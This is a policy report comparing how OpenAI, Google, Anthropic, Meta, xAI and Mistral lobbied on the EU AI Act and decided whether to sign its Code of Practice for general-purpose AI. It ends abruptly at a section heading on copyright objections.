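# How OpenAI's stance on the EU AI Act compares with those of Meta, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral

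## What the AI Act requires of model makers and what signing the Code changes

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral have signed the whole of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. xAI has signed one of its three chapters, and Meta has not signed any of it. The Code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the AI Act, binds all six companies whether they signed or not.

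The AI Act covers AI across the EU and applies to foreign companies that offer their products there. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed it as a law about applications of AI. Lawmakers added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Act therefore has two sets of rules, and a company can accept one while objecting to the other.

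### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

The original rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products, and sort them by how people use them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next level, high-risk systems, includes software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must set up risk management, logging, data quality checks and human oversight, and must register the system in an EU database, according to the Commission's guidance for companies. Chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties. All other systems carry no duties, and the Commission estimated when it drafted the law that they made up 85 per cent of AI systems.

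The later rules concern general-purpose AI models, which such products are built on. A model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). How customers later use the model does not affect this classification.

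If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on an OpenAI model, the firm carries the high-risk duties. OpenAI carries the duties of a model maker, which include telling the firm enough about the model to meet its own obligations. If OpenAI sold a CV-sorting tool itself, it would carry both sets of duties.

### What every model maker owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out four duties:

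- technical documentation on how the company trained and tested the model, for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and national authorities when they ask for it;
- information for downstream developers, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rights holders have opted out of text and data mining;
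- a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template.

Of these, the Act requires only the training summary to be public. Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, as Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes. This applies to every company compared here except Mistral.

Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can be exempt from producing the technical documentation and the information for downstream developers. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, so Mistral can claim the exemption for small open models, but neither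 Mistral nor Meta can claim it for a model in that top tier.

### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers specific to the most capable models. The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, covers significant effects on the EU market that can spread through the products built on a model. These effects must come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

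Makers of such models must meet all the requirements above and also notify the Commission. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development, sale and use, according to RGPD's *Article 55* page. They must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

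A model is presumed to be in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the marker for a general-purpose model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. On that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters passes 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

A company whose model exceeds the training threshold can challenge the presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also decide to place a model in the systemic-risk tier even if its training stayed below the threshold, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page.

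It is doubtful that 10^25 is still the right threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the load on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass it within months and the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. Its summary page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as under review, but 10^25 still applies for now.

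### Fines and powers

The maximum fine for model makers is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's better-known maximum of 7 per cent is for banned practices. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for Google or Meta the maximum is billions of euros. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a company can be fined for breaking the substantive rules, giving the Commission misleading answers or refusing it access to a model for evaluation. The breach must be intentional or negligent.

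The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would be hard to apply to open weights, since a developer cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if those fall short.

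### The three chapters of the Code

The Act requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without explaining how. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) gives this vagueness as the reason for the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all makers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

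The Transparency chapter is mostly a form that signatories fill in for each model. They keep every version for ten years and answer developers' requests for further information within 14 days, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2025). Some entries, such as energy use and the selection of training data, go only to the authorities.

Under the Copyright chapter, signatories promise that their web crawlers will not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers and will avoid sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. They must honour robots.txt, the standard file a website uses to list what crawlers should not access, along with other widely used opt-out signals. They also take measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints. The drafters softened other parts, dropping a requirement in earlier versions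 that companies look into the origin of data they had not crawled themselves.

Safety and Security asks for much more. A signatory writes a framework that explains how it will identify systemic risks, measure them and decide whether they are acceptable. Before it releases a model in the EU it carries out a full assessment and sends the AI Office a confidential report justifying its decision. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

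| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company largely sets its own standard of acceptable risk, and Paul Weiss found that the final text dropped much of the earlier drafts' detail about what a framework must contain. A model less capable than an open-weight model already available for download is exempt from the chapter's security measures, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

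### What a signature does

Signing the Code brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also lists the signatories. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have both accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. In its published answers on signing, the Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. It also promised there that the AI Office would at first treat a signatory that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith.

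A company that signs the Code can still be fined for breaking the Act. The Commission must take Code commitments into account when setting the fine, although Article 101 does not specify that they will reduce it. The Center for AI Safety wrote that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, and Paul Weiss asked whether the Code might amount to a safe harbour. Article 53 is more guarded. It lets a model maker "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard exists, but the Act reserves a formal presumption of conformity for companies that meet the standard.

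A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties as one that does, but must prove compliance by other adequate means. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. Meta could use this comparison even though it declined to sign. The Commission also warns non-signatories that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. xAI can use the Code to show compliance on safety and security, but must find its own way to do so on transparency and copyright.

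The Code creates no binding obligations of its own and, by its own terms, does not extend the Act. The law firm Paul Weiss nevertheless advised clients to weigh the risk of publicly accepting commitments that may go further than the law. Meta refused to sign for the same reason. Companies can sign or withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite them to sign again if the text changes.

### Dates

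- April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act.
- December 2023: the European Parliament and the member states reach political agreement.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the Code.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of model makers begin.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 (Eunews, 2025). These include Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

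The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The Omnibus did not delay the duties of model makers. The Commission's updated text shows no change to the four basic duties or to the 10^25 threshold, and DLA Piper (2026) lists the general-purpose rules among those still in place.

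The amendment did change who supervises the companies' products. When the same company or group makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office alone now supervises the system as well. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists exceptions, including police systems and some uses in finance. The AI Office alone also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, including Google Search, Facebook, Instagram and Musk's social network X.

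### The six companies

| Company | Home | Weights | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Closed for its leading models; some open-weight releases | ChatGPT subscriptions and paid access to its models |
| Google | United States | Closed for Gemini; open for the smaller Gemma models | Advertising, above all in search, and cloud computing |
| Anthropic | United States | Closed | Access to its Claude models, mostly for businesses and programmers |
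| Meta | United States | Open for the Llama models | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| xAI | United States | Closed for its newest models; open for some older ones | The chatbot Grok, closely tied to X |
| Mistral | France | Many open, some closed | Models and services for companies and governments |

OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling their models, so rules on models affect their main business. Customers who build high-risk products on those models will also want the documentation that the Act requires. Meta earns its money elsewhere and has given much of its AI away, so the limits of the open-weight exemption matter more to it than to Anthropic. Mistral shares that interest in open weights, and it is the only one of the six that can present its own burdens as a problem for European industry.

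## What OpenAI, Google and Mistral asked for while the law was being written, 2022 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission saw no need even to define them, because the law regulated only high-risk uses, according to Council minutes that Schyns (2023) cites in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. France proposed requirements for general-purpose models while it chaired the Council of national governments in the first half of 2022. Some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted general-purpose AI kept out of the law. OpenAI first met with the Commission during this debate.

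### OpenAI's four requests

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. They worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo (2023) obtained for TIME. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company seemed afraid of overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

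OpenAI responded in September with a seven-page White Paper for Commission and Council officials. Its main request concerned the French proposal, which exempted a general-purpose provider that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI said it studied misuse all the time, so the clause would penalise it and reward companies that avoided looking for it. It proposed instead to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps against it. It also wrote that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was by itself "not a high-risk system".

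The objection to the French clause was fair. But OpenAI's replacement wording let the company judge its own assessments without requiring an outside check.

Second, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment from a draft report by two parliamentary committees. The amendment would have made a system high-risk if it generated text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", with a similar rule for audio and video. GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E could both, in theory, produce such content. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to rely on the Act's disclosure rules instead, and suggested that these could require watermarks or some way of confirming which system had produced an image.

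OpenAI also asked for freedom to make safety updates quickly. Under the draft, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system required a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. OpenAI feared that this would delay fixes, such as those for new forms of hate speech. It wanted an exemption for safety changes that a provider did not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or rights. If harm did appear, the provider would undo the change and go through the assessment before trying again. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the rule might apply only to high-risk products that it or its customers built, and not to OpenAI as a maker of general-purpose systems.

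OpenAI's last request was about the list of high-risk uses. It agreed that software that makes hiring decisions belonged there. But the draft also listed "advertising vacancies", which could cover a customer's tool for drafting job descriptions, and "assessing students", which could cover a tool that suggests exam questions for a teacher to edit. OpenAI proposed limiting the wording to uses with a material effect on a person's job or education. It also wanted the Commission to be able to add and remove uses without long delays.

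### What OpenAI got, and Altman's threat

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. This was its opening position for the trilogue, and six months of negotiation followed, though Perrigo calls it the "final text" of the law. The text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it no longer included the amendment on realistic content. Makers of foundation models would instead have a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported this separate category for foundation models.

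Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of the dropped amendment on realistic content, "They got what they asked for." Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but resisted making them a legal minimum. This is slightly unfair, because the White Paper did offer to have misuse assessments written into the law, though only in exchange for avoiding the heavier regime. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had since changed substantially, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

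In May 2023, shortly after urging the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the Act but could "cease operating" in Europe if it found that impossible. He soon withdrew the remark and said OpenAI had no plans to leave. He had some reason for concern, since a Stanford study of the time found that model makers largely failed to meet the duties Parliament was proposing. OpenAI supported a foundation-model category, but evidently not everything Parliament wanted to include in it.

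### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google had made much the same case two months before the White Paper. In a July 2022 document quoted in TIME's *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe’s AI Rules*, it argued that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk", so the company that applied such a system to a high-risk use should carry the heavy duties. According to Schyns, Google also told the Commission that a general-purpose provider would find the Act's rules on data and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI in the Act.

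Supporters of regulation answered that only the developers know how they trained a model, and only they can change it. They argued that a small firm building a product on that model would be liable for faults it could neither see nor fix.

Google kept its position longer than OpenAI did. In September 2023 it accepted rules for the most capable foundation models, but only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In October, when negotiators were considering a stricter tier for those models, Google asked them to reject it and compared the idea to inspecting how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. Microsoft, by contrast, argued that month for rules on only the most capable models. Both companies also wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training data.

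Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own suggestions beside the three institutions' drafts and reworded dozens of articles. Corporate Europe Observatory gives few of the details, but reports that Meta thought the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright" and objected to reporting the environmental impact of foundation models. This doesn't establish what Meta wanted for open-weight models in these years. The same report mentions Anthropic only as a partner of Amazon and attributes no request to it. xAI launched in July 2023, after the trilogue had begun.

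Companies had far more access to lawmakers than their critics did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials reported in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. Google had ten meetings, while civil society groups had twelve in total. The group later put the corporate share of Commission meetings for the whole of 2023 at 78 per cent. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October 2023, 185 of them with industry, including seven with OpenAI. The parliamentary figures are incomplete because most MEPs did not have to report their meetings, and a count of meetings cannot establish whose arguments persuaded lawmakers.

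### Mistral's case against rules for models

Mistral started in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected to any regulation of models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in November 2023 (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He compared models to the programming language C, which lawmakers don't regulate even though programmers can use it to write malware, because they ban the malware instead. He argued that a language model is also a tool for building other things and does not justify a new kind of law.

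The argument is strong because the firm that builds a medical chatbot knows who will use it and what a wrong answer could do, while the maker of the underlying model often does not. Complying with rules for models also costs a small company as much as a large one. Google can hire a compliance department, but Mistral had about 20 employees, so a law aimed at large American companies might protect them from European competition. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that Parliament's version in effect prohibited the emergence of European language models.

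Mistral's first model exposed a weakness in the comparison with C, since a programming language does not come with bomb-making instructions. Mistral 7B, released in autumn 2023 without any moderation, could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which the chatbots of Meta, OpenAI and Google refused to do. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) quotes Mensch as saying, "It was not a mistake." He held that the maker of an application is responsible for its safety, while companies like Mistral should supply tools for adding safeguards. But a duty on application makers would not cover someone who runs an open-weight model at home, because that person is not selling an application.

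Critics in Europe also disputed the economic argument. Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that exempting model makers from duties would shift the costs to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use their models. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had already advised its members in 2022 not to sign an industry letter calling for general-purpose AI to be excluded from the Act, because it saw no benefit for them.

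### From the open letter to the December deal

Cédric O and two others initiated an open letter that executives from about 150 European companies signed soon after Parliament's vote. It warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for companies that develop foundation models, and asked decision-makers to revise the Act. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation of technology, even if that meant a different framework from the American one.

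That summer Mistral opened a Brussels office with O in charge of EU relations. Its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act just over two months after the company was founded (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with President Macron. Dust's founder later wrote that he had said something one week and heard the state's highest authority announce something based on it the next. In Germany the start-up Aleph Alpha, which also wanted rules for applications only, met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November.

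By October negotiators were discussing a tiered compromise in which the most capable models would face stricter duties and regular checks by independent auditors. On 10 November France and Germany asked the Council to withdraw the plans for foundation models, arguing that they would hurt companies like Mistral. Parliament's team walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he gave the Act a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%".

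Eight days later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper arguing that the dangers come from how people apply AI and not from the technology, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities and limits, and a governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that penalties could follow only after repeated breaches. A parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

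Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic obligations, along with binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Spain, which then chaired the Council, would not agree to anything beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

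The deal of December 2023 came close to Parliament's fallback position. It set minimum duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A Verfassungsblog analysis (2023) called the minimum duties "a tiger too toothless" and estimated that only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two others, crossed the threshold.

### The charges against O and the Microsoft deal

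On 20 December the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of swaying the government's position, and brought up O's financial interest in the company. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that France's transparency authority polices former ministers' conflicts of interest. He said the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023).

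Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in tech companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. The group describes his influence on the French position but cites no specific meeting between him and a former colleague. Neither its account nor PYMNTS's includes a reply from O or Mistral to the charge.

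In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in it. Mistral would use Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its customers. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying on the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap does not establish that Mistral was acting for anyone else, since it had its own reasons to oppose the rules, but it weakens the claim that looser rules would make Europe less dependent on American technology.

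### Who can take credit for the result

OpenAI accepted light duties on models but opposed the high-risk label, while Mistral opposed any binding duties on models. The law ended up nearer to OpenAI's position, but many others were also trying to shape it, including Google, Microsoft and the US government. In autumn 2022 the US government warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome", in a paper shared through Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). MEPs from the liberal Renew group had proposed lighter duties for model makers by June 2022, three months before the White Paper.

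The White Paper did not settle whether systems like ChatGPT would be classified as high-risk. Parliament's two lead negotiators still wanted that classification in March 2023, and they changed course only after the year's busiest month of lobbying. OpenAI's strongest case for having influenced the law is the exemption for tools that assist human decisions, which closely resembles what it had asked for. But other companies, including Uber, were also objecting that the high-risk list was too broad.

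Mistral gave France a national company to defend, as Aleph Alpha did for Germany, when the two governments could block the law. Their position predated Mistral. In its *Comment on the Council’s General Approach* (2022), Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, opposed including general-purpose AI four months before Mistral was founded. France, Germany and Italy failed to keep binding duties out of the Act, though Parliament gave up several of its demands, including fundamental-rights checks by model makers.

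The threshold served Mistral better than the joint paper would have. According to The Decoder, the three governments had wanted the same voluntary rules for large and small providers, partly because they feared that binding rules for only the large, mostly American providers would reduce trust in smaller European ones. Under the final text, the strict tier applied first to OpenAI, and Mistral's models at the time were below the threshold. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us", though he still objected to any reading of the Act that would force Mistral to disclose business secrets.

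## Who signed the Code of Practice in 2025, who refused, and why

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and all six companies had announced a decision by the end of the month.

| Company | Announced | What it signed | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | By 11 July | Whole Code | Had asked a week earlier for a two-year delay to the Act |
| OpenAI | 11 July | Whole Code | Conditional on the AI Board's approval; wanted simpler compliance for start-ups |
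| Meta | 18 July | Nothing | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the Act's scope |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Whole Code | Benefits depend on thoughtful implementation and flexible standards |
| Google | 30 July | Whole Code | Copyright, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | 31 July | Safety and Security chapter only | Other parts harm innovation; copyright terms overreach |

Mistral was the first to agree to sign, though the exact date is unclear. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) called OpenAI the second leading AI company to agree, after Mistral. OpenAI has since described itself as the first American company to do so.

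None of the six companies has changed its position. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. It listed xAI separately as a signatory of only one chapter, and did not list Meta. The 21 also include Microsoft, Amazon and Aleph Alpha, the German start-up that had wanted rules only for applications.

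### What the companies said about the drafts

Independent experts began drafting the Code in July 2024, and nearly 1,400 participants joined the first round, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research note for the European Parliament. OpenAI took part and supported the process from the start. In *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI predicted that codes of practice would supply much of the detail missing from the law, and said it looked forward to working on them with the AI Office. In September 2024 it also signed the core commitments of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the Act. Signatories committed only to adopting a governance strategy, mapping high-risk systems "to the extent feasible", and teaching staff about AI.

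Google and Meta criticised the drafts in public. In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction". He objected to its provisions on copyright and third-party testing, and hinted that Google's signature could depend on talks at that month's AI summit in Paris, according to DIGIT. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, went further at a company event in Brussels on 4 February, calling the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and complaining of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). Meta had therefore come out against signing five months before the text was final.

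Threats not to sign gave the companies leverage, since a voluntary code needs signatories. By the time the third draft appeared, several large providers had said they would not sign the second, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. But the Commission could impose "common rules" of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so companies that wanted a softer text also had a reason to let the drafting succeed.

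Some MEPs thought the drafters had already conceded too much. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, was the first to sign a protest letter in March. He told Fortune (2025) that American pressure might have helped weaken the text, and that it was naive to hope concessions would satisfy the Trump administration. Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology rules at the Paris summit a month before the letter, which fits Benifei's account. But Benifei was guessing at the drafters' motives, and the companies had also been asking for the same changes.

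### The July call for a delay

On 3 July, a week before the Code came out, executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act. They wanted to postpone the duties of model makers, due that August, and the high-risk duties, due a year later (Euronews, 2025). In their letter, quoted in RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, they asked for time for "reasonable implementation" and for "further simplification of the new rules". ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* names Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as a signatory.

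Google and Meta had also called for a delay, partly because the Code was late, according to Claims Journal (2025). The complaint was reasonable, because the Code was due in May and companies that meant to rely on it had about three weeks after its publication before their duties began. The Commission refused to move the legal deadlines.

Mistral then committed to the Code within eight days of the letter. This was less inconsistent than it looks, because Mistral had asked for more time and failed to get it, and the Code offered a small company a ready-made way to show compliance. Mistral could also sign and still argue, as it had in 2023, that the law should leave models alone. The letter itself is harder to explain, because Mensch had taken a milder public line on regulation only three months earlier, according to a Tech Policy Press article that accused industry of "propaganda" against the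 Code.

### Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed

OpenAI presented signing as a continuation of its existing practices. It cited its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023 for deciding how to release powerful models safely, and its system cards, which report what a new model can do and which risks the company tested for. OpenAI wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that this work had helped to inform "a workable Code of Practice". Its one formal condition was that the AI Board approve the current version, which the Board did on 1 August.

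OpenAI used most of that announcement to launch a European programme offering data centres, ChatGPT for schools, partnerships with governments and national funds for start-ups. It also complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible, though on behalf of small European firms and not for itself. OpenAI hopes to sell to European governments, so it has an interest in being seen to follow European law. This probably mattered at least as much as the overlap with its safety policies.

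Anthropic gave the warmest endorsement. It wrote that the Code advances "transparency, safety and accountability", and that the required safety frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. It added only mild caveats, saying that the Act and the Code would help Europe "if thoughtfully implemented" and that standards should stay flexible because the industry is still working out how to assess systemic risks. It did not object to any measure, ask for changes to the text or mention copyright.

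Anthropic's request for flexibility is more significant than its tone suggests. As an example, it cited a recent revision of its own policy, which clarified which attackers its security standard for more capable models had to withstand. A company that can change that list can also change how much security it must provide. Anthropic also wanted groups like the Frontier Model Forum to help set common standards. It called the Forum a third party, although the Forum is an industry body and Anthropic is a member.

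Of the companies that signed, Google had the most complaints. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google granted that the final version served Europe's economic goals better than the first draft. It still feared that the rules might depart from EU copyright law, delay approvals or force companies to reveal trade secrets, and so hold back European AI. It argued that delay would hurt Europeans as well as Google, estimating that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034 if people get the tools promptly. It did not explain how much of that sum the Code put at risk.

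Even so, Google accepted every measure, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) noted. In its statement, Google placed its hopes in how the Code would be applied. Signing gives it some influence over that through a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Meta has no seat on the taskforce because it didn't sign.

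### Why xAI signed one chapter and Meta none

xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two that apply to every model maker. Its post of 31 July, quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), began by saying that the company "supports AI safety". It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions "over-reach". There is a consistent principle here, that regulators may police the dangers of powerful models but should leave documentation and training data to the developer. The law does not recognise it, so xAI must still prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

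Kaplan announced Meta's refusal in a LinkedIn post on 18 July. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said Meta refused because the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Kaplan also cited the delay letter to show that European businesses shared Meta's view, according to the longer text on TipRanks. The letter is weak support for refusing to sign, because it asked for a pause in the law and Mistral signed both the letter and the Code.

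The Commission offers legal certainty to companies that accept its reading of the Act. If Meta thinks that reading is wrong, a stronger argument for its refusal is that signing would mean adopting the reading in practice before any court had ruled. By refusing, Meta remains free to argue for a narrower reading, but it has to do more work to prove compliance and will probably face more questions from the AI Office.

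*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the American government took a similar view, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a company could decline, but it was not a free choice, because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

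The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the Code's assurance that it adds no obligations, but this is a statement of intent and can't settle whether a particular measure goes too far.

The official approval also leaves open whether the Code goes beyond the Act. On 1 August 2025 the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, which set out model makers' duties, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board agreed. But Article 56 requires a code to cover "at least" the obligations in the Act, so a code that covered them all and added more would also be found adequate.

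Comparing the Code with the Act gives Meta some support. The Code's safety chapter turns the four broad duties that Article 55 sets for models with systemic risk into a long list of specific practices. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), companies must regularly remind employees of their whistleblower policy, let staff challenge decisions about risk, and promise not to retaliate against those who take concerns to the authorities. None of these requirements appears in Article 55. The drafters could fairly answer that a risk assessment is worth little if employees are afraid to question it, but that argument supports the requirements as good practice without showing that they are in the law.

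The transparency chapter is closer to the statute. In the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its single commitment restates the documentation duties already in Article 53.

Kaplan's claim that the Code goes "far beyond the scope" of the Act is an exaggeration. The Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is so vague that someone has to specify what it requires, and the Act lets Meta do this differently from the Code. Kaplan also did not name any measure he considered out of scope, so his claim is hard to test. His complaint about legal uncertainty is stronger in one respect. The Commission stressed that following the Code does not replace a company's wider obligations under EU law, particularly on copyright, so a signatory can keep every promise in the copyright chapter and still lose a lawsuit.

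### The copyright objections

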